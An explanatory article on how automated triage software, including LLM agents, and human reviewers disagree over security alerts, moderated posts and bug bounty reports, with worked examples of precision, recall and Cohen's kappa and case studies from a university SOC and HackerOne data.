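# Disagreements between automated triage and human reviewers in security work

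## How alerts, reported posts and bug reports are sorted

Triage is the first sorting of incoming items into those to close and those that need more work, and in what order. In computer security and on online platforms, the items are alerts about possible attacks, posts that may break a platform's rules, and reports of software flaws. They often arrive faster than staff can read them, so organizations leave part of the sorting to software. The program or person sorting an item reaches a verdict on what it is, such as benign, uncertain or malicious for an alert, and valid or invalid for a bug report. Dismissal closes the item without further review. Escalation passes it to a person, or to a more senior one, for a further decision. Programs and people often reach different verdicts on the same item, and the consequences depend on the step at which they disagree and on who can notice.

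### From detection rule to closed ticket

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems and investigates alerts about possible attacks. Monitoring software makes the first decision by comparing network traffic and system logs with signatures of known attacks, or with a model of normal behavior. It raises an alert when activity matches a signature or differs from the model. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes three tiers of analysts who handle these alerts. Tier 1, often junior staff, does the triage. Tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 handles major incidents and searches for hidden threats.

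Tier 1 can receive a very large number of alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues reports 115 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022 at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. The SOC, which had a team of nine, received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes how the security company Sophos handles alerts in the security operations center (SOC) it runs for many client organizations. An alert might be titled "Unfamiliar sign-in properties", meaning that someone has logged in to an account in an unusual way. Software first removes duplicates and applies filtering rules. Another program then scores the alert and, if the score falls below a threshold, closes it before any analyst sees it.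 Otherwise the alert joins a ranked queue. An analyst then either closes it, which immediately labels it benign, or adds it to an investigation with related alerts and logs. The client receives the investigation with suggested remedies, and the alert usually gets its final label after the clean-up.

The last step is to close the incident and record why. In Microsoft Sentinel, a product for managing alerts, the analyst must choose one of five reasons: true positive, benign positive (suspicious but expected), false positive caused by bad alert logic, false positive caused by bad data, or undetermined.

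Wrongly closing an alert does different harm from wrongly escalating one. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so a dismissed attack continues undetected, while a harmless alert that tier 1 escalates takes up analysts' time and adds to the overload. People also dismiss real attacks. Yang and colleagues recall that in the data breach at the retailer Target, alerts fired before the attack and the SOC did not heed them. Since 2020 the Illinois center has had a router that handles a subset of alerts without human involvement, for instance by blocking the network addresses involved, and an error there could shut out a legitimate researcher. Triage also cannot catch attacks that detection missed. The network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the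 study period.

### From flag to appeal

Software also checks posts on Facebook and Instagram first. Meta, which owns both, says in *How technology detects violations* (last updated in October 2023) that for most categories of violation, its systems find more than 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it, and that most removals are automatic. Posts with unclear sentiment, complex language or imagery that depends on context go to human reviewers. Meta ranks these posts by severity (how much harm they could do), virality (how fast they are spreading) and the likelihood that they break a rule. User-reported posts enter the same system, and software routes them to reviewers with the right language and expertise, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*.

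If the software or the reviewer wrongly removes a post, its author knows and can appeal. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires most platforms to allow appeals. A harmful post that stays up goes unchallenged unless someone who saw it reports it, and even then a person may never review it. In *How We Review Content* (2020), Meta announced that it would rely on automated systems first for all types of violation. Its teams would become less likely to review low-severity reports about posts that few people were seeing, and would spend more time on appeals.

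Six years later, software has taken over much of the human part as well. In *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, Hutchinson (2026) relayed Meta's statement that AI does half of its content review, a share due to grow by the end of the year. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) described the same plan as rerouting requests for human review to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reported that people who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI.

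Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether the change has made moderation worse. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone. Meta answered that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. Both accounts could be true, because moderation can improve on average while getting worse for the posts that need the most context, which the older arrangement sent to people.

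### From submission to payment

A bug bounty program pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws. HackerOne runs such programs for other organizations and sells a triage service for them. Its *Hai Triage* describes the steps. At intake, AI agents check whether a report falls within the program's scope, filter out spam and reports of flaws already submitted, and ask the researcher for any missing information. Human experts oversee this process. An analyst then tries to reproduce the flaw, with AI supplying context from past findings. If the analyst succeeds, the client receives a report with the steps to reproduce the flaw, its severity and a suggested fix. People at the client decide on the repair and the payment, and HackerOne's staff mediate if the researcher objects.

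HackerOne puts the share of invalid submissions at 60 to 80%, and AI tools have been adding more low-quality reports. Accepting a bad report wastes engineers' time, while rejecting a good one leaves the flaw open for someone else to find and the researcher unpaid. A wrongly rejected report is more likely to come to light than an attack dismissed in a SOC, because the researcher has a working demonstration and a financial reason to argue, whereas only the attacker is certain that the SOC made a mistake.

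### Counting the errors

The usual measures of triage all come from one table. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, ten of them real attacks, and its software escalates 40.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Dismissed | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The 32 harmless alerts that the software escalated are false positives, and the two attacks that it dismissed are false negatives. Precision is the share of escalated items that are real, here 8 of 40, or 20%. Recall is the share of real items that the software escalated, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all incoming items that are real, here 1%.

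When few alerts are real attacks, some impressive figures are nearly useless. Software that dismissed all 1,000 alerts would be right 99% of the time and catch nothing. The software in the table wrongly dismisses a fifth of the attacks, but those mistakes make up only about 0.2% of its dismissals. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure.

The low base rate of real attacks also reduces precision. Yang and colleagues could tie only 0.01% of their alerts to true attacks. At that rate, software with the same recall and the same tendency to flag harmless alerts would raise about 400 alarms for each real attack it caught. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, trace this observation to Stefan Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy and treat the effect as a main cause of alert fatigue. They argue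 that the designer of a filter should first set a tolerable share of missed threats, typically under 2% in working systems, and then suppress as many alerts as that limit allows, rather than aim for overall accuracy. Their reason is that a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time, while a missed attack can do almost any amount of damage.

### Rules, classifiers and agents

The simplest automated triage is a fixed rule that a person writes. In Sentinel, an analyst who keeps seeing false alarms from a known security scanner can create a rule that closes matching incidents at once and records why. Microsoft sets these rules to expire after 24 hours by default to reduce the chance of a false negative, since activity that is harmless during maintenance may be a real intrusion the next day. It also suggests narrow conditions, such as a particular user at a particular address, rather than the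 user or the address alone. Such a rule is easy to read and check, but it makes mistakes when conditions change and nobody updates it.

A trained classifier learns its criteria from past decisions. The Sophos system, AACT, relies mainly on how often analysts have recently investigated similar alerts. It calculates these rates over the past day, week and month for alerts of the same category, at the same client or across all clients, and for the accounts and machines involved. It uses the rates and a few fixed properties of the alert to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate it. The operator chooses the threshold below which the system closes the alert, and a higher threshold saves more work but misses more threats.

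Turcotte and colleagues report that the system closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts over six months, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. They could measure that rate only because the system sends human analysts a sample of the alerts it would have closed. The sample is also useful for training, because the developers exclude alerts the system closed so that it does not learn from its own output. In all but two cases, the security event behind a missed alert also set off other alerts that the system scored correctly. Both exceptions resulted from analysts mislabeling earlier alerts. The method's weakness is that the classifier predicts what analysts do, so it reproduces their mistakes as well as their skill.

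An agent built on an LLM can query the logs, read the result, choose the next search and write a verdict with its reasons, which an analyst can inspect and override. Earlier automation, as Tsegai and colleagues explain, follows a set procedure and does not decide what else to look up when the evidence is thin. Microsoft sells an LLM agent for its Defender security product. When a supported alert appears, the agent assigns it to itself and weighs the evidence. If it judges the alert to be a false alarm, it marks it as a false positive and resolves it, but if it finds an attack, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Analysts can change either classification, but they routinely see only the incidents the agent judges malicious.

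Checking every post with a large language model (LLM) is often too slow and expensive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms instead use small, fast classifiers for most posts and LLMs for gray areas, such as sarcasm or complex harassment, which LLMs can judge against the platform's written policy. The choice of model affects the verdicts. In research the paper reviews, some older models trained to follow instructions labeled too few messages as abusive, while others with additional safety training labeled too many.

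### What makes a verdict correct

Whether an alert reflects a real attack is a question of fact, but answering it can take a long time. At the Illinois center, the investigation after a successful attack lasted 53 days on average, and 65% of the attacks needed more than one analyst, whereas a triage verdict is due within minutes or hours. Two reviewers can also agree on everything that happened and still label the alert differently. Yang and colleagues classed at least 27% of the alerts as attack attempts, which were malicious but failed, and 49% as benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched something that had a legitimate explanation. For example, an organization may knowingly run an outdated version of Java because an old system depends on it. Interviews by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, suggest that most of what analysts experience as false positives are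 benign triggers. Sentinel has a separate closing reason for benign triggers, while the Defender agent must classify them as true or false positives.

An analyst can often test a vulnerability report directly by following the researcher's steps to see whether the flaw appears. Anyone with access to the same system can repeat the test, which can settle a dispute over whether the flaw exists. Settling a dispute over how severe the flaw is, or whether it falls within the program's scope, depends on the program's rules and on judgment.

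Everyone can usually see what a reported post says, and the question is whether it breaks a written rule. More evidence helps only up to a point. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which the sentence "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" sounded neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice, which a transcript does not record. In another, human annotators agreed only moderately on whether subtly toxic statements were harmful. In a third, ratings varied with the annotator's personality. People inclined to think badly of themselves marked significantly more messages as harmful, while people with a more rational outlook tended to rate the same messages as neutral.

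## What counts as a disagreement

The measured rate of disagreement between a triage program and human reviewers can vary several-fold depending on which differences are counted. For example, a program may mark an alert as malicious, rate it high priority and recommend disconnecting the computer involved. An analyst may think the activity is harmless, or that it is too early to tell. She may agree that it is an attack but consider it minor, or agree with the rating too but leave the computer connected because a colleague has already blocked the attacker. In one university SOC, the same 108 tickets give a disagreement rate of 6% or of at least 35%, depending on the definition.

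### Verdict, uncertainty, severity and action

The simplest disagreement is over the verdict, as when one side labels an alert benign and the other labels it malicious, or one side accepts a bug report that the other rejects. If both use the same definitions, at least one is wrong.

If either the software or the human reviewer is uncertain, the two do not contradict each other, because the uncertain side has not reached a verdict. Whether the record shows that uncertainty depends on which answers the software can give. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes an AI assistant that researchers at the University of South Florida built for a university SOC. Reports from an early version ended in a verdict of benign or malicious. With only those two options, a doubtful case must be counted as either agreement or conflict.

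*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction for data labeling. It separates adjacent errors, where a label lands in the category next to the true one, from larger errors, and treats adjacent errors as less harmful. This applies only partly to triage, because changing an alert from uncertain to benign moves it just one category but can close it for good.

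Two reviewers can also agree on the verdict but disagree about severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on a search for flaws in open-source software. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, but only 1,094 as high or critical. They therefore rejected 165 findings and lowered the severity of 493, about three times as many. The sample exaggerates how one-sided the model's errors are because it includes only findings the model rated high or critical, and so leaves out any serious flaws it rated lower.

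Finally, the automated and human verdicts can match even when the recommended actions differ. Anthropic (2026) counts a "won't fix" finding as a true positive. This is a real bug that the maintainers are unlikely to address, for example because it affects code that attackers cannot normally reach. A maintainer who declines to fix such a bug has not disputed that it exists.

### Why severity ratings differ

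Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists up to three severity ratings for one flaw, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer, and all three can differ. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a flaw in the storage software MinIO that the model rated critical, the outside firm high and MinIO medium. An attacker would already need a powerful credential to exploit it, and could then only read data. The model also rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, while its maintainers gave it a low score of 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would again need privileged access first. Facts like these depend on how people install and run the software, and are hard to determine from source code.

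Of 27 published flaws that Help Net Security covers, 14 had mismatched ratings, and the model had overstated 13 of them. Garrity points out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the public list gives ratings without the measurements behind them, so the three assessors may have used different scales, which could explain some of the gap.

Automated triage and human reviewers can disagree even when they use the same scale. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines eight ratings, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much data the flaw exposes, into a score from 0 to 10. The formula is fixed, so the same eight ratings always give the same score. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight older LLMs 240 bug bounty reports for which the vendor and the researcher had agreed on the ratings. The best setup without extra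 training put 49.58% of reports at the right severity level, while answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39.17%. Every setup without extra training overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports.

Feng and colleagues attribute the overestimates to three errors. The models treated possible harm as if the report had demonstrated it. They counted serious damage as damage that crosses from one security authority to another, which CVSS rates separately. When a report left out details, they assumed the worst case. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files but did not disclose any data. Every model that gave a usable answer still rated the loss of confidentiality as high, and one model's justification was that overwriting files could let the attacker run programs and so read data.

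The official scores are open to dispute too. For four of the reports, Feng and colleagues compared the score on Huntr, the bug bounty platform, with the one in the US National Vulnerability Database. Three pairs differed. One report scored 9.4 and 9.8, both critical, so the disagreement is only over the score, not the severity level. Another scored 9.3 on Huntr, which is critical, and 8.8 in the database, which is high. The widest gap was for a website that let users change an account's e-mail address without entering a password. Huntr scored it 8.1, counting a takeover of the account, which the researcher who reported the flaw never claimed. The database scored it 3.5. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, scored it 6.1, which is too low by Huntr's score and too high by the database's. Feng and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say how much of the roughly 50% failure rate is model error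 and how much is disagreement that any two competent assessors would have.

### Disagreement, error and override

Automated triage and a human reviewer disagree when they give different answers to the same question, which anyone who has both answers can check. An answer is an error when it conflicts with the facts or the applicable rule, so finding errors requires a reference answer against which to score both the software and the reviewer. If both dismiss a real attack as routine, the record shows agreement even though both are wrong. If a question has more than one defensible answer, they can disagree without either being wrong.

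*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors from legitimate variation in how people label text. An annotation error is a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misread instruction. Legitimate variation comes from ambiguity in the task or differences between people, so more care does not remove it. The paper cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. The distinction also applies to security work, particularly to severity ratings and posts whose meaning depends on context, but the proportion probably does not, because preferences leave more room for taste than security alerts do.

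An override is a reviewer's recorded decision to replace the machine's verdict or recommended action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes error detection as identifying inadequate behavior and then deciding whether to override. A reviewer can identify a mistake without overriding it, for example because it doesn't affect the outcome. She can also override a correct verdict.

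Many overrides are partial. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which concerns software that advises doctors, divides doctors' responses into accepting, modifying and rejecting a recommendation. A doctor who prescribes the recommended drug at a lower dose has modified the recommendation. A system that recorded only "accept" or "reject" would have to count that as full agreement or none. Security analysts do something similar when they file most of a machine's report but delete its last paragraph.

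### An AI assistant in a university SOC

The South Florida researchers then studied how working analysts used the assistant. They spent 14 months in the SOC, doing the same job as its staff, and gave analysts access to the assistant for the last four months. The study covers 108 tickets between April 29 and July 31, 2026.

An analyst loads a ticket, and the assistant searches logs, looks up addresses and devices, and drafts a report with an assessment, evidence and a recommendation. The assistant can only read data, so it cannot block an address, disable an account or close a ticket, and the analyst makes every final decision. The language models ran on a machine inside the organization to keep sensitive data there. Most tickets went to GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model with 30 billion parameters, but analysts could choose one of two others.

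Analysts chose whether to use the assistant and which tickets to bring to it. The SOC's managers gave access only to more experienced staff, who were less likely to miss a mistake in a draft. Six of the ten analysts who worked there during the period appear in the data, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets. Analysts barely used the assistant at first, because it gave its search results as text and they wanted to see the evidence. At the end of May the researchers added screenshots of the pages the tools had used. All but three of the tickets date from after that change.

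For every ticket, two researchers compared the assistant's draft with the report the analyst filed. They classified both verdicts as benign, uncertain or malicious and noted what the analyst had kept, cut or added. Working separately on the last 78 tickets, they agreed on 2,322 of 2,340 coding decisions, for a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.965. This kappa measures how consistently the researchers coded the tickets, not whether the analysts agreed with the assistant.

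In the study, analysts kept some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%).

| Assistant's draft | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

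Analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of the changes lowered the alarm. The two exceptions were drafts that went from uncertain to malicious. Changes to the recommended action also went one way. Analysts deleted the proposed action on 34 tickets and filed a report recommending none, and the researchers saw no case in which an analyst added an action or chose a stronger one. (The two groups of 34 overlap but are not the same tickets.)

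The overall rates make the assistant's judgment look more widely accepted than it was. All 38 benign drafts closed as benign, and analysts had nothing to delete from their recommendations because benign drafts propose no action. Of the other 70 drafts, which all raised some suspicion, analysts kept the verdict on 34 and the recommendation on 36, or about half in each case.

The rate of disagreement depends on what counts as one. In only seven tickets, or 6%, was one verdict malicious and the other benign. Including the 29 tickets where one side was uncertain raises the rate to 33%. In two more, both verdicts were malicious, but the analyst deleted the recommended action because the user's account was already disabled or the traffic already blocked. In total, the two sides differed on verdict or action in at least 38 tickets, or 35%.

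Comparing the wording of the reports would have missed most of the disagreement. The researchers scored how much of each draft survived in the final report. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and devices. The median was 97.4% when the verdicts matched, 96.4% when one side was uncertain, and 67.9% when the verdicts conflicted outright. Analysts who deleted the recommendation usually kept nearly everything else, so an organization that tracked how often its staff reuse AI drafts could easily mistake these deletions for agreement.

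### The cases behind the numbers

Fifteen of the 26 alerts that went from uncertain to benign came from a single detection rule. The rule fires when a device contacts the kind of address that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, assigns by default to its tunnels. A tunnel makes a service on a private network reachable from outside. Students use tunnels for ordinary projects, but attackers also use them to control machines they have broken into. In one such alert, which the researchers reproduce, the sender admits being unable to confirm the cause and asks the SOC to check that the traffic is legitimate.

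The assistant had no tool that could answer that, so it stayed uncertain. The analysts knew that students on this network run their own devices and that tunnels are common there. The researchers thought the assistant reasoned properly but lacked a base rate. That seems right, though what the analysts knew was about tunnels in general. Malware using a tunnel on a student's laptop would set off the same alert, and an analyst would dismiss it for the same reason. The same evidence reasonably supports both the assistant's view that an attack could not be ruled out and the analysts' view that one was too unlikely to pursue.

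In all seven outright conflicts, the assistant classified the activity as malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. The researchers think six of these could have gone either way. Five of those six depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when its traffic matches the signature of an attack. In four of the five, traffic resembling the commands attackers use to control infected machines had arrived from Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud addresses, and the firewall had already blocked it. The assistant reported that no reputation service had flagged the source, but still classified the traffic as malicious. The analysts had the same facts, saw that nothing had got through, and closed the tickets.

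Much of this conflict may be about the meaning of "benign". The assistant's label describes what the sender was apparently trying to do, while the analysts' label seems to describe whether the university had a problem. Yang and colleagues' category of attack attempts, which are malicious but unsuccessful, would fit both readings. Some sets of labels have no such category. Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* have a label for benign triggers, such as an authorized penetration test, but it doesn't fit a stranger's blocked attack, which is unauthorized and intended to harm. It is also unclear whether the traffic was an attack, because a signature can match innocent traffic, and a clean reputation is weak evidence about a cloud address that many customers may use in turn.

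Only one of the seven was a clear error by the assistant. A Windows computer had contacted a public service that tells users their own internet address. The detection rule exists because some password-stealing programs use such services to report a victim's location. As background, the alert linked to a page about one of these programs, identified by its hash (a file fingerprint). The assistant treated the file as something found on the computer, named the malware and wrote that the traffic matched its behavior, although it also reported in the same draft that it had found no matching activity on the machine. The analyst needed only to read the alert carefully to catch the error, without local knowledge or a different tolerance for risk.

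Another error did not show up in the comparison of verdicts. While investigating a tunnel alert, the assistant listed a web address as a suspicious sign. The address had the right form for a Cloudflare tunnel, but it appeared neither in the alert nor in the tools' output, because the model had invented it. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered the invention only by asking where the address came from. The researchers take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it is a single case, and an invented detail that nobody asked about would not have shown up in the analyst's behavior. On 12 other tickets, the assistant's searches returned nothing and analysts filled in the missing device, user or traffic details by hand. A comparison of verdicts leaves out these failures too.

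A disagreement can also be resolved during the work. Banstola and colleagues describe an alert from their earlier test about a possible SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web request. The rule had matched the word "reverse", which is also the name of a database function. The assistant called the alert malicious and recommended isolating the server. When the analyst, one of the researchers, told it to look at the traffic, it found a request for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in the file name and changed its verdict to a likely false positive. Because the two then agreed, a log of only the final answers would show no disagreement and no error. In the later study, analysts rarely argued with the assistant like this. They sent it further messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets and otherwise accepted the draft or rewrote it themselves.

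### Why the study cannot show who was right

The table would look the same whether the analysts had corrected 34 false alarms or dismissed 34 real attacks. False alarms are much more likely for most of the tickets, given how few alerts are real attacks and what the researchers found when they read the conflicts. But the closing report records only what an analyst decided, and the researchers did not check whether any tickets closed as benign later turned out to be break-ins. Neither side can therefore be scored against a known correct answer.

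The analysts were also not independent judges, because they read the assistant's draft before settling on a verdict. The assistant drafted 38 tickets as benign, and the analysts closed all of them as benign. The assistant may have been accurate, or the analysts may have been reluctant to reopen cases that looked finished. The researchers suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. That would remove the draft's influence, but it would produce another opinion, which would settle very little about the blocked traffic from cloud addresses.

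The selection of tickets also limits the figures. Analysts may have brought the assistant alerts that they expected it to handle well, and the 15 tunnel alerts from one rule make up more than a third of the changed verdicts. A company that bans tunnels on its network might have treated the same drafts differently. The assistant also changed during the study, as the researchers revised its instructions and analysts wrote their own.

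A disagreement between the machine and an analyst is not always a machine error, because the analyst can be wrong. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* describes a study in which 12 employees of a security operations center (SOC) judged whether real alarms from their own workplace indicated a real security problem. They were right in 83% of cases and could seldom justify their decisions correctly. The sample is small, but at that rate about one in six of the analyst verdicts used to grade the machine would be wrong.

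## Measuring how often machine and reviewer agree

The agreement rate is the share of items on which an organization's software and its reviewers reach the same verdict. It can be measured even when nobody knows who was right. It is a poor guide when most items belong to one class, as they do in most security triage, because a program can score well by matching reviewers on that class alone.

In the earlier example of a SOC with 1,000 alerts, the software escalated 40 and caught eight of the ten attacks. If the analysts judge every alert correctly, the software agrees with them on 966 alerts, or 96.6%. A program that dismissed every alert would agree with them more often, on 99%.

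### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. His kappa compares the agreement two raters reach with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here κ is kappa and pₒ is the observed agreement rate. The expected rate, pₑ, is what the two would reach if each gave every verdict as often as now but paid no attention to the item. With two possible verdicts, such as "attack" and "harmless", it is

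pₑ = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − r)

where m is the share of items the machine calls attacks and r is the share the reviewer calls attacks. The first product is the chance that both say "attack", and the second is the chance that both say "harmless". Since 1 − pₑ is the most that two raters could gain over chance, kappa is the fraction of that gain they achieve. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

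In the SOC example, m is 0.04 and r is 0.01, so pₑ is 0.9508 and kappa is about 0.31. The program that dismisses everything gets a kappa of 0, because its observed agreement of 99% equals the agreement expected by chance.

Real data can be just as lopsided. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fail when they make commercial recommendations. The two sets of failures matched in 95.1% of cases. But about 96% of each company's failures fell into a single category, so chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement, and kappa was 0.29.

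Many papers describe kappa values in words using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which labels 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect". The cutoffs are arbitrary, and they mislead most when one class dominates. Two careful raters can then agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa, a paradox that *AdversaBench* (2026) credits to Feinstein and Cicchetti. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says such imbalance is normal when researchers label security data, and warns that high agreement with a low kappa need not mean poor work. A low kappa should therefore be read alongside the agreement on each class.

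### GPT-5 and 1,989 bug reports

*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a Stevens Institute of Technology study of bug bounty reports, gives enough detail to measure agreement. It covers 9,942 reports from 316 programs that HackerOne had made public. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 of them as valid and marked them "resolved", meaning that the program confirmed and fixed the flaw. They had rejected the other 1,400 as invalid, with labels such as "informative", "not applicable" or "spam".

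The researchers set aside a random fifth of the reports, 1,989, as a test set with the same proportion of valid reports as the full set. They gave each one to GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, and to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the prompt, they told the model that it was an expert bug bounty reviewer, gave it the text of the report, and asked it to answer 1 if the report was valid or 0 if it was informative, not applicable or spam. They included no examples or program rules and did not let the model answer "uncertain". For comparison, they trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on the other 7,953 reports.

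| | Agreement with reviewers | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.2% | 91.2% | 27.5% | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek | 78.9% | 84.6% | 43.9% | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa, trained on reports | 88.1% | 95.6% | 42.5% | 0.44 |
| Accepting everything | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The study does not give kappa, but anyone can work it out from the published recall figures. About 1,709 of the test reports were valid and 280 invalid. Applying GPT-5's recall to those totals, and rounding to fit its published precision, gives these counts:

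| | Reviewers: valid | Reviewers: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: valid | 1,558 | 203 | 1,761 |
| GPT-5: invalid | 151 | 77 | 228 |
| Total | 1,709 | 280 | 1,989 |

GPT-5 and the reviewers agreed on 1,558 + 77 reports, so pₒ is 0.822. GPT-5 accepted 88.5% of the reports and the reviewers accepted 85.9%, so pₑ is 0.885 × 0.859 + 0.115 × 0.141, or 0.777. Kappa is therefore 0.045 / 0.223, or about 0.20.

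GPT-5 agreed with reviewers on 82.2% of reports, less often than a program that accepted every report would have. It accepted 203 of the 280 invalid reports. Reviewers had accepted 151 of the 228 reports it rejected, about two thirds, so a company that used it to close reports automatically would mostly have closed valid ones.

Class imbalance does not explain the low kappa here. If GPT-5 kept the same recall for each class and only the mix of reports changed, its kappa would never rise above about 0.22. Of the two large models, DeepSeek has the higher kappa, but GPT-5 agreed with reviewers more often, mainly because it accepted more reports in a sample where most were valid.

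Most of the models' mistakes involved information missing from the text. Some reports described a plausible flaw in a system that the program did not cover. Others put their evidence in screenshots or videos, which the models did not see. One reporter found a real leak of file paths, but the reviewer closed the report as "informative" because the affected site was out of scope. "Invalid" in this study therefore includes true findings that a program chose not to act on. A more capable model given the same text might not do much better on those.

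### Adding the reviewers' reasons

Zheng and colleagues then gave GPT-5 some of what reviewers know, but only for reports of information disclosure, the most common type, where a system reveals something it should keep private. They sorted the reasons for rejecting these reports into categories, such as version numbers that are already public and credentials used only for testing. For each new report, a program found up to three very similar past reports and added them to the prompt, along with the reason for any that reviewers had rejected.

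| Information given to GPT-5 | Agreement | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 78.1% | 87.2% | 29.3% |
| Report and program scope | 69.9% | 76.8% | 33.3% |
| Report and similar past cases | 88.5% | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Report, scope and past cases | 80.3% | 79.1% | 86.3% |

When given past cases, GPT-5 rejected almost three times as many of the invalid reports and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. The recall figures imply that about 84% of this subset was valid, which puts kappa at roughly 0.17 without past cases and 0.63 with them. The agreement rate rose by only ten percentage points, which greatly understates the improvement.

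Giving a model the list of systems each program covers reduced its agreement with reviewers, even though out-of-scope reports were a main source of error. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the lists, mostly web addresses, were too general to help. A model can learn from them which sites are covered, but little about what the program's reviewers consider harmless.

Some of the gain from past cases may come from near-copies. In the researchers' example, GPT-5 wrongly rejected a report that relied on a video to show that a hacker's e-mail address had leaked. The lookup found an earlier report, cited in the new one, that spelled out the same problem. Such precedents are useful in practice because bug bounty programs receive many repeats, but they would help less with a new kind of flaw.

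### Do reviewers favor well-known reporters?

Reviewers may be inconsistent with one another, which limits how closely any model can match them. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of reports that described the same type of weakness in nearly the same words but had different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation on HackerOne got the better outcome in 155 pairs (60%), and the one with the lower reputation did in 66 (25%). In the other 38, the two reporters had equal reputations.

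One pair of reports concerned clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a real page under a fake one so that visitors click on things they cannot see. The demonstrations in the two reports were nearly identical. Palo Alto Software accepted the one from a reporter with a reputation of 8,342 and fixed the flaw. Kubernetes, an open-source software project, received the other from a reporter with a reputation of 44 and closed it as informative.

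Favoritism is not the only possible explanation for this. Reputation is largely a record of past verdicts. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a reporter gains 7 points for a resolved report and up to 50 more for a large payment, and loses 5 for a report marked not applicable and 10 for spam. Reporters with high scores have been right more often, and they may choose better targets. Flaws described in similar words can also differ in seriousness. The Kubernetes reviewers explained their decision by saying that a hijacked click on that site could not change anything sensitive. The same flaw could matter in an application where a click does change something.

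In a second test, Zheng and colleagues looked at reports that RoBERTa had rejected. Reviewers had accepted 59% of those from the half of reporters with higher reputations and 31% of those from the other half. The researchers conclude that reviewers are more lenient toward reporters they trust. However, their figures also imply that about 93% of all reports from the first group were valid, compared with 79% from the second. If RoBERTa had made mistakes at the same rates in both groups, that difference alone would have raised the acceptance rate from 31% to about 61%, so impartial reviewers could have produced the whole gap. The test cannot rule out favoritism either, because lenient reviewing would increase the share of reports counted as valid in the first group.

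When reviewers accept one report and reject another with almost the same text, a model given only the text will probably give both the same verdict and so disagree with the reviewers on one of them.

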